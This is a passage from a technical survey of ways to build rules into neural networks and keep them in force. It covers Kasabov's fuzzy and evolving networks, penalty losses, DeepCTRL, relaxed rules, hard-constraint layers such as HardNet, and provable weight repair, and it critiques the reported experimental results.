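The errors do not support his conclusion. Before training on B, the zeroed network had an error of 0.22 on A, 17 times the ordinary network's 0.013. The forgetting coefficient is measured from 0.22, so it excludes any accuracy the network lost at zeroing. Kasabov gives no error for the fuzzy network just before zeroing. If it was close to 0.013, the coefficient measured from there would be about 15. Even after training on B, the ordinary network's error on A was only about a quarter of the zeroed network's.

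The adaptation coefficient has a similar flaw, because a high initial error raises it. The zeroed network's error on B fell from 0.55 to 0.025, giving a coefficient of 22. The ordinary network's error fell from 0.08 to 0.0055, giving a lower coefficient, although its final error was less than a quarter of the zeroed network's.

The zeroed network did reach an error of 0.025 in only 500 passes, and its error on A stayed at 0.2 through 3,000 passes on B. But Kasabov gives no figure for the ordinary network after 500 passes, so the table does not show which network learns faster.

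His procedure also calls for repeating the measurement on the next pair of sets and averaging the two, but he states only the coefficients for the first pair. In the second round, when the networks moved from B to C, the ordinary network's error on B rose from 0.0055 to 0.037, a forgetting coefficient of 6.7. The zeroed network's error rose from 0.009 to 0.09, a coefficient of 10. The average over both rounds is about 5.5 for each network. The table lists no second zeroing before the training on C, and without one the zeroed network forgot B at least as badly as the ordinary network.

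When Kasabov ran the extracted rules separately in a standard fuzzy inference procedure, their error on A was 0.41, higher than that of the network they came from. A person reading the rules would therefore miss part of what even the zeroed network computed.

Kasabov suggested choosing the threshold with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings. The search could aim for a desired ratio of adaptation to forgetting. Both coefficients use the network after zeroing as their baseline, so a search for a high ratio could favour the thresholds that do the most damage. Measuring the error on the old data before zeroing would avoid this.

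### The Iris experiment

Zeroing looks better in the Iris flower results. Kasabov trained a fuzzy network on 90 flowers, and it classified 87 of them correctly. It also classified all 30 flowers in a test set correctly, but only 23 of the 30 in a third set. He then zeroed all weights with an absolute value below 1.0 and trained the network for 50 passes on the third set alone. After that, it classified all 30 flowers in the third set correctly, and its scores on the original flowers and the test set were unchanged.

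Here the comparison starts from the network before zeroing, so it includes any loss from that step. The network kept its accuracy on the old data, at least after the extra training. But Kasabov did not train an unzeroed copy on the same 30 flowers, and that copy might have done just as well. The new flowers also came from the same three species as the old ones, so learning them required little forgetting. A harder test would be a case where the old answers become wrong, as can happen with a stock market or a damaged aircraft.

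### Networks that add rules while they run

In 1996 Kasabov left the option of adding units for new data to later work, and by 2001 he had made it the basis of a new design. *Evolving Fuzzy Neural Networks for Supervised/Unsupervised On-line, Knowledge-Based Learning* (Kasabov, 2001) lists FuNN among the systems that cannot update their rules through continued training without catastrophic forgetting. Its alternative, the evolving fuzzy neural network (EFuNN), keeps FuNN's five layers but starts with few or no rule units. Each unit, called a rule node, stores a point in the input space and a conclusion, much like a DCS cell, but it also has a radius that limits which examples it can learn from.

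The distance between two inputs compares their lists of membership degrees, *p* and *q*:

*D* = Σ|*p* − *q*| / Σ(*p* + *q*)

This is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs that share no label. The network learns from each example once:

1. It finds the rule node nearest to the example.
2. If the example lies outside that node's radius, it creates a new node at the example.
3. If the example lies inside the radius but the network's output is wrong by more than a tolerance *E*, it also creates a new node.
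4. Otherwise it moves the nearest node towards the example and adjusts the node's conclusion.
5. At intervals it merges similar nodes and deletes those that meet a pruning rule.

In step 4 the node moves 1/*N* of the way to the new example, where *N* is the number of examples the node represents. If *N* includes the new example, the node's position is the plain average of all its examples, so an example from a year ago counts as much as one from today. A DCS centre, by contrast, gradually loses its earliest inputs.

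Kasabov claims that learning a new example does not make an EFuNN forget old ones, because each example changes only one node. This is slightly too strong, since a new node takes over some of the inputs that its neighbours used to handle. In one test he trained an EFuNN on clearly spoken digits and then tested it on other speakers with office noise in the background. It recognised 77% of the words, and 86.6% when it went on learning during the test. He does not report how well it recognised clean speech afterwards, although his own forgetting coefficient requires that measurement.

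### Inserting a rule as a node

An engineer can insert a rule at any time by adding a node. For the rule "if the speed is low and the altitude is low, the correction is small", the node gets a weight of 1 from each of the two condition labels, a weight of 1 to the output label, and zero for all other weights. *Rule Insertion and Rule Extraction from Evolving Fuzzy Neural Networks* (Kasabov and Woodford, 1999) describes an earlier version in which the two condition weights are 0.5. To insert a rule about exact numbers, the engineer uses the membership degrees of those numbers as the weights.

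The new node is centered where the labels peak, and at first it covers much less than the labels do. If its radius is 0.1, which is a typical starting value, and the altitude is exactly at its label's peak, the node covers only speeds that are "low" to a degree of at least 0.8. For example, if "low" peaks at 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.7, the node covers speeds only up to 0.54. Examples at higher speeds can create new nodes with different conclusions. If no node covers an input, the network still uses the most active node, so the radius does not confine the outputs to a region.

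If an example contradicts an inserted rule by more than *E*, training leaves the rule unchanged and adds a new node beside it, so a badly wrong rule can survive next to its own correction. If an example roughly agrees with the rule, training moves the rule toward it. In the 1999 experiments, a node moved half of the distance to each example, which leaves less than 1% of the inserted position after seven updates. Under the later 1/*N* formula, the effect depends on the rule's starting value of *N*. If the engineer counts the rule as one example, nine more reduce its share of the average to a tenth, but if the engineer counts it as 1,000, nine more hardly move it. The starting count would then work as a rule strength, although Kasabov does not propose this.

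### Merging and pruning

Without merging, an EFuNN would keep adding nodes. Nodes can merge if their outputs differ by less than *E*, no node with a different output lies closer to them, and the merged node's radius stays below a maximum. The merged node's position is either the plain average of the old nodes' positions or an average weighted by the number of examples each represents. If a weighted merge combines an inserted rule that counts as one example with a node that represents 99, the merged node lies 1% of the way from the old node to the rule. The network can also leave the node nearest to another class out of the merge, as a "guard" that keeps the border between the classes in place.

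*Evolving Fuzzy Neural Networks for On-line Knowledge Discovery* (Kasabov, 2001) demonstrates rule merging on economic data from European Union countries and the United States. The network predicted the next year's output per person from inflation, interest rates, unemployment and current output. Training on the data up to 1998 produced seven rules. When Kasabov added the data for 1999, with pruning and forgetting switched off, the rule for 18 examples absorbed a rule for two, leaving six. The error on the training data stayed below 1% of average output, which suggests that the merged network still fitted the earlier years. Kasabov interprets the drop in the number of rules as a sign that the economies may be converging, but he calls this an idealised prediction, and the number also depends on the maximum radius he chose.

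Pruning removes a node completely. The simplest version deletes a node if

age > OLD and correct uses < Pr × age

where the age is the number of examples since the node's creation, and a correct use is an example for which the node was rightly the winner. The designer sets OLD and Pr in advance. With Pr at 0.05, a node that has passed the age limit and seen 200 examples needs at least ten correct uses to survive.

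This deletion rule can remove knowledge about rare events. If OLD is 60 examples, a value that Kasabov and Woodford mention, and the network receives one example a second, a rule inserted for engine failure would qualify for deletion after about a minute of normal flight. A safety limit that contradicts the recorded data could also be deleted, because its node would never be counted as correctly used.

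The 1999 version of the pruning rule is safer in this respect. Besides age and low activity, it requires a crowded neighbourhood and weak connections before a node is likely to be pruned. An emergency rule with full-strength weights and no near neighbours meets neither condition. *Adaptive Learning System and Method* (Kasabov, 2006), a patent on these networks, keeps the simpler rule but can optionally widen the radius of nodes left out of a merger by a small amount, giving them more chances to win. That would not help a rule for a failure that has not yet happened, so an engineer would have to exempt such a rule from pruning and merging.

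### The gas-furnace and Iris tests

Kasabov and Woodford tried the whole insert-train-extract cycle on a standard series of 292 measurements from a gas furnace. The network predicted the carbon dioxide produced from an earlier carbon dioxide value and an earlier methane value. They worked in three stages:

1. They trained an EFuNN once on the first half of the data, which produced 112 rule nodes, and tested it on all the data.
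2. They trained it further on the whole series, which raised the number to 201, and tested it again.
3. They extracted the rules and combined those with the same labels, averaging their positions. They inserted the resulting 35 rules into a new network and tested it without further training.

The second stage trained the network on the first half of the data again, so it could not test Kasabov and Woodford's conclusion that the network had kept its memory of that half while learning the rest. The network also seems to have stored many of the measurements almost individually, since it had 112 nodes for about 146 examples. The third stage cut the number of rules by 83%, but Kasabov and Woodford present the accuracy only as plots without error figures, so it is hard to tell how the cut affected it.

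Their Iris test started with three simple rules, such as "if the petal length and petal width are small, the flower is Setosa". Before any training, these rules classified 130 of the 150 flowers correctly. Training on all 150 flowers raised this to 150. When the 17 rules extracted from the trained network were inserted into a new one, it classified 143 correctly. Extracting and reinserting the rules therefore lost some of what training had added, without anyone choosing what to lose. All these scores are for flowers used in training, so they do not measure accuracy on new flowers.

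### Who chooses what to forget

*DENFIS* (Kasabov and Song, 2002) describes a successor to EFuNN that forgets old data but keeps its rules. Each rule's conclusion is a linear equation fitted to examples. A forgetting factor, typically between 0.8 and 1, reduces the weight of earlier examples at every update. A lower factor makes old examples fade faster, and a factor of 1 prevents fading. The factor does not apply to the rule's position, which stops moving once its cluster of examples reaches a maximum size. Old data can therefore still determine where a rule applies long after they have stopped affecting its conclusion.

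| Method | What disappears | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Weak weights, whatever rule or data they came from | The size of the weight |
| Merging | The separate positions of similar rules | Their distance and the similarity of their outputs |
| Pruning | A whole rule node | Its age and its number of correct uses |
| Forgetting factor | The influence of older data on a rule's conclusion | The number of later updates |
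| Deletion by hand | A chosen rule node | A person |

With the first four methods, a person chooses thresholds in advance and the network applies them to whatever it has learned. This suits share prices, where nobody needs to approve the loss of each old pattern, but not an engineer who wants to withdraw one limit or make sure another stays. The engineer could delete a node by hand, and its neighbours would then take over its inputs, as happens when a DCS cell is deleted.

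Whether deleting a node also removes the data behind it depends on how unusual those data were. Kasabov trained an EFuNN to distinguish two types of leukaemia from the activity of 11 genes. The first 71 samples produced 13 nodes. The network misclassified the 72nd, which was very different from the others, and created a 14th node for it. If a laboratory then found it had mislabelled this sample, deleting the new node would return the rules to their earlier state, as long as no later sample had arrived. If the sample had closely matched an existing node, the network would have averaged it into that node, and no single deletion could have removed it.

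## Rules that act during training: penalties, relaxed rules and output layers

An engineer inserts a rule into one of Kasabov's fuzzy networks only once, and later learning can move, merge or delete it. A rule can stay in force longer if it affects every training step. In deep networks, which have many layers and usually no unit that stands for a single rule, an engineer can do this in three ways. The engineer can add a rule-breaking penalty to the error that training reduces, write the rule by hand and let training adjust only some of its numbers, or add a final layer that replaces forbidden outputs with permitted ones.

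### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training improves a network in small steps, so it needs a number that shrinks gradually as the network gets closer to obeying the rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) derives such a number for logical rules about a network's outputs. Suppose a classifier gives each of three categories a probability of 0.5, and the rule is that exactly one category applies. If each category applied independently with its given probability, the rule would hold 37.5% of the time. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.98. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the rule would hold 68.4% of the time and the loss would fall to 0.38. The calculation doesn't use the correct category, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images.

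For rules that compare numbers, Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, turn "*a* is at most *b*" into a smooth version of max(*a* − *b*, 0):

γ × log(e^((*a* − *b*)/γ) + 1)

As γ decreases, this approaches the exact maximum. With γ = 0.1, an output of 3 under a limit of 2 has a loss of 1.00, and an output of exactly 2 has a loss of 0.07 although the rule permits it. For two conditions joined by AND, the loss is a smooth maximum of their separate losses, and for OR it is a smooth minimum.

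Chevallier and Whyte used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that as γ tends to zero, the loss tends to zero exactly when the rule holds. They then used Isabelle to generate the training code. They had found mistakes in the code for an earlier method by Innes and Ramamoorthy. That code handled "not equal" differently from the published definition and had no loss for "until". A robot needs "until" for rules such as not tipping a cup until it is above the bowl.

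A rule can be translated correctly into a loss and still train the network badly. The flight rule is equivalent to "the input is outside the box, or the output is at most 2". At speed 0.75 and altitude 6, the speed is 0.05 from the edge of the box, while an output of 2.8 is 0.8 over the limit. The loss for the whole rule is the smaller of these two, 0.05. It depends only on the inputs, so changing the weights cannot reduce it, and the network gets almost no signal to lower its output. The engineer can avoid this by applying the penalty for "output at most 2" directly to the examples inside the box.

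### The gap that a penalty leaves

Even a well-built penalty has to compete with the data. Suppose the recorded flights call for an output *y* of 3 at some point in the box, where the limit is 2. With a squared penalty of strength *s*, training minimises the following whenever *y* is above 2:

(*y* − 3)² + *s*(*y* − 2)²

The slope is zero at *y* = (3 + 2*s*)/(1 + *s*), which is 2.5 for *s* = 1, 2.1 for *s* = 9 and 2.01 for *s* = 99. The output never reaches the limit of 2, because the penalty's slope is zero there while the error on the data still falls as *y* increases.

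A penalty proportional to the excess, *s*(*y* − 2), has the same slope however small the excess is, so the output settles at exactly 2 once *s* is at least 2. But as with the rule strength λ in the earlier example, a value that works for one set of flights can fail for the next. If 5 fits later flights best, *s* has to be at least 6.

These sums assume that *y* can change independently. In a network, however, outputs share weights, and the penalty acts only on the inputs where training evaluates it. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them between −2 and 2, with different limits in four parts of that range. The network with a penalty broke the limits by up to 3.70, compared with 3.16 for a network with no rule.

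### Choosing the strength after training

The strength of an ordinary penalty has to be set before training, and changing it requires retraining. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (2021) introduced DeepCTRL to avoid this. One part of the network learns a representation of the labelled data, and another learns a representation of the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the rule's representation gets when the two are combined. Training uses many random values of α, so the user can choose α after training.

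DeepCTRL also handles rules that have no usable gradient. For the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease, it adds a little random noise to a patient's blood pressure and checks whether the predicted risk moves in the same direction.

Seo and Arik (2022), in a Google post of the same title, describe a test on a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. The network predicts the pendulum's next state from its current one. The rule, based on energy conservation, is that a pendulum with friction cannot gain energy by itself. Increasing the strength of an ordinary penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 raised the share of predictions that obeyed the rule from 0.7 to 0.9 but did not reduce the prediction error. DeepCTRL matched the lowest error of the networks trained with this penalty and could obey the rule more often than any of them. However, no setting of α makes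 a violation impossible.

A user can turn a rule down at once by lowering α, but even setting α to zero does not remove the rule's effect on the weights. The 2021 paper reports that a network at α = 0 can still be more accurate than a conventionally trained one, and attributes this to the range of α values used in training.

### Hand-written rules with trainable numbers

Bureš, Hnětynka and colleagues (2021), in *Towards fuzzification of adaptation rules in self-adaptive architectures*, study software that reorganises itself while it runs, often using if-then rules that engineers have tested and tuned. Replacing those rules with an ordinary neural network would discard that knowledge. They propose starting with a rule that already works as a program and relaxing one part of it at a time. The software can learn more as the designer relaxes more of the rule, but it also needs more data and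 becomes harder to predict.

In their main example, a factory's software lets a worker into a workplace under three conditions:

- The time is between 20 minutes before the worker's shift and 20 minutes after it.
- The worker is close to the right gate.
- The latest headgear record shows that the worker has taken protective headgear and not returned it.

Workers who depend on public transport may regularly arrive earlier than that. The designer can make the two time limits trainable and leave the other conditions fixed. A fixed condition contributes exactly 0 or 1. A trainable lower limit on a quantity *x* contributes

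σ(*p* × ((*x* − min)/(max − min) − *w*))

where *w* is the trainable weight, min and max are the lowest and highest limits the designer will accept, and *p* sets how sharp the limit is. For *k* conditions joined by AND, the network computes

σ(*p* × (sum of the conditions − *k* + ½))

Bureš and colleagues set *p* to 10. This is the same as an AND unit in KBANN with link weights of 10, except that training cannot change the links.

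The fixed conditions are therefore hard rules. If the worker has no headgear, that condition contributes 0 and the other two contribute at most 2 in total. The expression in brackets is then at most −½ and the output at most 0.007, so the software refuses entry however training has changed the time limits.

The trainable limits are less secure. Bureš and colleagues say that training cannot move them more than an hour before or after the shift, but their formula does not enforce this. It allows *w* to fall below zero, and because the permitted range is ten hours long, *w* = −0.1 would let workers in two hours early. A more flexible version adds up bell-shaped curves centred inside the range, plus a trainable constant. Far outside the range only the constant remains, and if it is positive, the software treats any hour of the night as the right time. An engineer could fix both problems by adding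 a fixed condition that the time is within an hour of the shift.

The extended account by Bureš, Hnětynka and colleagues, *Generating adaptation rule-specific neural networks*, compares three relaxed versions with an ordinary network. It uses two datasets of about 500,000 cases each, one random and one partly from a factory simulation.

| Network | Trainable weights | Accuracy, random data | Accuracy, partly simulated data |
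|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68,353 | 99.159% | 99.393% |
| Two trainable time limits | 2 | 98.878% | 92.867% |
| Flexible time condition | 21 | 99.999% | 99.993% |
| All three conditions trainable | 1,227 | 99.978% | 99.575% |

The relaxed networks also trained several times faster. Two time limits are enough to reproduce the original rule almost exactly, so the weak result of 92.867% must come from training, which apparently did not find the right values.

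The original rule supplied the correct answers in both datasets, so accuracy measures how often a network agrees with that rule and cannot show whether the network has improved on it. Bureš and colleagues intend the networks to learn later from cases where people override the software, but the factory experiment does not test this.

They also use a relaxed rule as a safeguard for an ordinary network. Their university has software that assigns students' programming exercises to computers for testing. In an experiment with that software's job records, the network replaced hand-written rules for choosing a computer, and the safeguard had to keep long jobs away from computers reserved for short ones. For a long job, the safeguard multiplies the raw scores of the reserved computers by zero and adds 1 to the scores of the regular ones. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities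 that add up to 1. Accuracy stayed at about 85% with the safeguard.

However, a computer with a score of zero can still be chosen. If a regular computer has a raw score of −3 and a reserved one has 5, the safeguard changes the scores to −2 and 0, and the long job goes to the reserved computer with 88% probability. The safeguard works only if some regular computer has a raw score above −1. Replacing the reserved computers' scores with a very large negative number would remove the problem.

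### Layers that make a violation impossible

To enforce a single limit such as *y* ≤ 2, the last step of the network can output the smaller of *y* and 2. When limits involve more than one output, the layer has to find a permitted combination. It usually does this by projection, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted point. Finding that point can require a separate optimisation for every input, which is slow.

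Min and Azizan's HardNet replaces the optimisation with a formula. The network proposes a list of outputs *f*, and the limits have the form

*l* ≤ *Af* ≤ *u*

where *A* is a table of numbers that combines the outputs into the quantities to be limited. *A*, *l* and *u* may all depend on the input. The layer returns

*f* + *A*⁺ [max(0, *l* − *Af*) − max(0, *Af* − *u*)]

where *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A*, which converts a required change in the limited quantities back into a change in the outputs. Every quantity that breaks a limit moves exactly to that limit, and every other quantity stays as it was.

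Suppose the first of two control surfaces may move by at most 2, and the sum of both movements may be at most 3. The network outputs 3 and −1. The first movement is too large, but the sum of 2 is allowed. HardNet lowers the first movement to 2 and keeps the sum at 2, so it returns 2 and 0. The nearest permitted point is 2 and −1, but HardNet's answer is faster to compute.

The guarantee holds for any network in front of the layer, whatever its weights, so it applies from the first training step. It requires that a permitted output exist for every input and that the limited quantities be independent of each other, which means there cannot be more of them than outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that the layer does not reduce the network's expressive power. If the plain network can approximate any function of some kind, the network with the layer can approximate any such function that obeys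 the limits, because the layer can increase the output's distance from a permitted target by at most a constant factor.

Newer layers relax these conditions. *CAffNet* (2026) guarantees any number of limits of the same linear kind, even when some are redundant. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to curved limits by repeatedly approximating them with straight ones and moving the network's output part of the way towards the permitted set.

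Similar layers exist for networks that generate artificial tables, such as made-up patient records. The layer in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) goes through a row one column at a time and, if a value breaks the rules given the earlier columns, changes it as little as possible. It cannot enforce rules that contain "or", but the Disjunctive Refinement Layer in *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) can. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives an example of such a rule: if the sum of two columns is greater than 10, the difference between two others must be less than 5. This rule needs "or" because its if-part concerns generated values, which are outputs. The flight rule does not, because its if-part concerns only the inputs, and whether they are in the box is already known when the layer runs.

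Stoian and Giunchiglia report that their layer eliminated all violations, even in generators that had often broken the rules. It also made the generated data more useful for training other models, raising their F1-score (a measure of accuracy) by 21.4% in the best case.

### What the guarantee costs

Min and Azizan twice ran the test with four sets of limits, once with training data from the middle of the range and once with data from the whole range. They also included DC3, which corrects violations by taking small steps towards the permitted set.

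| Method | Error, data from the middle | Largest violation | Error, data from the whole range | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

HardNet was much more accurate than the other networks only where they had no data and the limits supplied the missing information. With data from the whole range, its error was slightly higher than theirs, but it was still the only method without violations. In the first test, training HardNet took 5.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the network without a rule.

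Computing time grows with the number of limits. In a second test, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 unknowns, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet met all the conditions and came within about 1% of a conventional solver's result, in 7 milliseconds instead of 1,182. But it took 1,344 seconds to train, 17 times as long as the network with a penalty. The penalty network met the inequalities but missed all 50 equations, by up to 0.4.

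The layer can also stop the network from learning. Suppose the network outputs 2.8 inside the box, the layer changes this to 2, and the right answer is 1.5. If the network output fell slightly, to 2.7, the layer would still return 2, so the error would not change and training would get no signal to lower the output. Min and Azizan show that the signal vanishes completely if there are as many limits as outputs and the network output violates all of them. They consider this rare in practice, because other examples in the same batch usually still change the weights. They also suggest training with a penalty instead of the layer for the first few rounds.

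With one output and one limit, as in the aircraft example, every proposal above the limit has this problem. An adaptive controller is also more exposed to it than a network that trains on mixed batches, because an aircraft in steady flight produces very similar examples for long periods. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) warns of the same effect in a different layer design. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), it is generally less well understood how close training with such layers gets to the best permitted solution, especially when the layer changes the outputs a lot.

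Clamping can also produce unrealistic outputs. In real data, values often stay a small distance inside a limit, but a clamp puts every value that breaks the limit exactly on it. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) finds that with a clamp in the training loop, training no longer pushes a generator to learn that distance. The paper instead changes the coordinates so that every number the network can produce stands for a permitted value. For an upper limit of 2, for example, the network could produce a number *z* and output 2 − e^*z*, which is always below 2. Changing the coordinates for every rule did worse than clamping on five of six standard datasets. A hybrid that chose between the two methods for each rule did better than clamping on three datasets and matched it on the other three.

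### At the border of the box

The first version of the flight limit cut off the output only inside the box, so the output jumped from 2 to 3.3 as the speed passed 0.8. A projection layer has the same fault if its limit applies only inside the box. Training does not remove the jump, because the target output in the data is 3.3 just outside the box and the rule does not allow that value just inside.

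HardNet's limits can vary with the input, so the engineer could let the limit rise steadily from 2 at speed 0.8 to 4.3 at speed 0.9. At altitude 6, the output then rises with the limit, without a jump. But at speed 0.85, which the original rule does not cover, the output is 3.15 instead of the 3.8 that fits the data. The engineer can't both confine the rule to its box and avoid a jump in the output unless the data already satisfy the limit at the border.

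### When the rule is wrong

The best argument for soft rules is that many rules are only roughly true. Seo and Arik tested this with the blood-pressure rule. They called patients "usual" if they had both high blood pressure and heart disease, or neither, and "unusual" otherwise, and compared four datasets with different shares of usual patients. When about 30% of patients were usual, the error rose steadily as the rule's strength, α, increased. An intermediate α worked best at 40% and 50%. Full strength was best only at 77%, where the error fell steadily as α increased.

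A hard limit that is too low can also be difficult to detect. If the right answer is 3 and the layer caps the output at 2, training raises the network's proposal only until it passes 2, because raising it further doesn't change the output. The proposal may stay at 2.05, which looks like a trivial disagreement with the limit. To detect a wrong limit, an engineer should therefore compare the layer's outputs with the recorded answers, not with the network's proposals.

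An average improvement is not enough for a limit that protects people or equipment, and Min and Azizan's third test supports a hard rule. A simulated wheeled robot had to pass two obstacles, and its route was scored on distance and effort, with lower scores being better. With a penalty, the robot scored 480 but broke the safety conditions. With HardNet, it scored 519, about 8% higher, without any violation. A conventional safety filter, which makes only the smallest necessary correction to a standard controller at each moment, also avoided violations but scored 948. The safety conditions were stricter than not hitting the obstacles, and the penalised robot did appear to miss them. Whether the 8% increase is acceptable depends on how much of that safety margin the designer needs.

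### Which guarantees survive further learning

A penalty has an effect only as long as it remains part of training. Even then, new data can lead the network to break the rule. Suppose the small network from the beginning goes on learning at speed 0.9 and altitude 6, where the right correction is 4.3. No flight enters the box, but a penalty needs no recorded answers, so the engineer can apply it to an invented input at the top corner of the box. With a squared penalty of strength 9, training settles at *w* = 6.1. The output at the corner is then 2.23, which is lower than the 3.4 it would reach without the penalty but still over the limit. The penalty also holds the output at speed 0.9 down to 2.7, well below the correct 4.3.

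A layer that caps the output inside the box avoids both problems, because the output at the corner stays at 2 even if *w* rises to 10. Training cannot change the cap or the fixed conditions in a relaxed rule, so both remain in force. The trainable limits remain in force only if the software returns them to their permitted range after each update.

A layer's guarantee holds as long as every output passes through the layer and the limits remain correct. In the robot test, the limits on the controls came from a known model of how the robot moves. If damage changed how the robot responded, the layer would still enforce the same limits, but they might no longer keep the robot clear of the obstacles. Like the cut-off in the first example, the layer only hides values above the limit, so making the network itself obey the limit would mean editing its weights.

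## Editing a trained network so that a rule holds over a region

Provable repair looks for a small change to a trained network's weights that makes a rule hold for every input in a region. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced the problem under this name. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the network a little longer on examples it gets wrong. Fine-tuning can correct those examples, but it guarantees nothing about the inputs between them and often makes correct outputs wrong.

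### From infinitely many inputs to a few corners

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them one by one. ReLU networks allow a shortcut because they divide the input space into pieces and are linear on each one. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The borders between pieces are straight and lie where units switch.

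A linear function on such a piece reaches its largest value at a corner, so if the output is at most 2 at every corner, it is at most 2 throughout the piece. An engineer can therefore cut the region along the borders of the pieces, list the corners of the resulting parts, and enforce the limit only at those corners.

A network with two units shows the whole procedure:

f(*x*) = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1)

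where relu(*x*) means max(0, *x*). This function rises from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose a new rule requires f to be at most 0.5 whenever *x* is between 2 and 3. Neither unit switches in that interval, so it lies in a single piece and its corners are 2 and 3. If the two output weights are *a* and *b*, at first 1 and −1, the rule becomes two inequalities:

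2*a* + *b* ≤ 0.5 (at *x* = 2)

3*a* + 2*b* ≤ 0.5 (at *x* = 3)

Linear programming can find the weights that satisfy both with the smallest total change, |*a* − 1| + |*b* + 1|. Lowering *a* reduces f(2) twice as much as lowering *b* by the same amount, so the best solution lowers *a* to 0.75 and leaves *b* unchanged. This gives f(2) = 0.5 and f(3) = 0.25, and the rule holds at every point between 2 and 3.

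The repair also changes outputs that the rule does not cover. At *x* = 5, the output falls from 1 to −0.25, and at *x* = 10 it falls to −1.5. The new function is 1 − *x*/4 for every *x* above 1, so the side effect grows with distance from the region, and even a small change in a weight can change the output a lot.

The engineer could add the requirement f(5) = 1 to the linear program. The solution is then *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.25, which gives f(1) = 0 and f(9) = 2, although both should be 1. No choice of output weights can lower f between 2 and 3 and leave it at 1 on both sides, because f would have to bend near 2 and 3, and in this network it bends only at 0 and 1.

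### Separating the switches from the values

Output weights are easier to edit because no ReLU comes after them. A weight in an earlier layer affects both the values on each piece and the position of the pieces. If the second unit's input weight rises from 1 to 2, the unit computes relu(2*x* − 1) and switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, so the corners the engineer listed are no longer correct. Because of this, repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

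Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on in both copies. The second copy computes the output. Repair changes a single layer of the second copy, so the pieces stay where they were and the output at each corner depends linearly on the weight changes. Linear programming can therefore be applied to any layer, and it finds the smallest change that works or proves that no change to that layer would work.

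The repaired network has twice as many weights, and its output can jump at the border between two pieces. Suppose only the second copy in the example gets the weight of 2. Just below *x* = 1, the first copy keeps the second unit off and the output is about 1, but just above it the unit turns on with a value of about 1 and the output drops to about 0. Sotoudeh and Thakur check each corner on a border from both sides, so a jump cannot break the rule. A flight controller might still be unable to use a network whose output jumps.

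### Aircraft, digits and photographs

The aircraft test used a network with 13,350 weights from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. The network takes five numbers that describe the situation around the aircraft and gives one of five advisories about turning. In one part of the input space, a safety rule permits only two of the advisories, but the network sometimes gave one of the other three.

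That part of the input space has five dimensions, but the available method for finding the pieces could handle only two on a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices. In one of two image tests, they made repairs along lines, each running from a clean handwritten digit to a foggy version of it through every amount of fog in between. In the other, the network had to correctly classify 752 photographs that image networks commonly get wrong, so the repair covered separate points instead of regions.

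| Test | Repaired inputs | Loss on other inputs | Gain on similar inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, last layer | 10 slices | 0 of 5,466 | 5,176 of 5,466 corrected | 21 seconds |
| Foggy digits, second layer | 100 lines | 2.4 points | 42.9 points | 10 min 56 s |
| Foggy digits, last layer | 100 lines | 5.9 points | 46.0 points | 18 seconds |
| Photographs, best layer | 752 images | 5.3 points | Not measured | 8 min 28 s |

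The repair succeeded on all the inputs it covered. In the aircraft test, it also kept all 5,466 sampled correct outputs correct. Fine-tuning made 650 of these wrong and had still not corrected all its training points when Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped it after 78 minutes. They add that an earlier exact method had repaired only three inputs of the same network in a few days, while theirs handled more than 150,000 corners in under thirty seconds.

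The guarantee covers only the ten slices. Each slice is a plane, which has no volume in the five-dimensional input space, so the inputs from a real flight would almost never lie exactly on one. Outside the slices, 290 of 5,466 known violations remained after the repair, so the network still breaks the safety rule elsewhere in the full region.

Permitting either of two advisories causes another difficulty, because a linear program cannot express "or". At each corner, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two already scored higher. The corner argument then works only if all corners of a piece get the same advisory. Suppose the two permitted advisories score 1 and 0 at one corner and 0 and 1 at another, while a forbidden one scores 0.9 at both. Halfway between the corners, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, so the forbidden advisory's score is the highest.

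Fine-tuning did well on the foggy digits with the better of two settings. It took 1.6 seconds, raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 3.2 points, which is better than repairing the last layer on all three measures. With the worse setting, accuracy on clean digits fell by 31.4 points. Fine-tuning also used only sampled points on each line, so there is no proof that the result holds for the amounts of fog in between. Someone who wants good average accuracy may still prefer it, but the proof matters more for a safety limit.

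### A patch that acts only in the region

The two-unit network could not confine its correction to the interval because it had no bends there. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, supply the missing bends by adding a small patch network for each faulty piece. Their method, REASSURE, works as follows:

1. Find the piece that contains the faulty input.
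2. Find the linear correction *p* that makes the piece obey the rule with the smallest possible change to any output.
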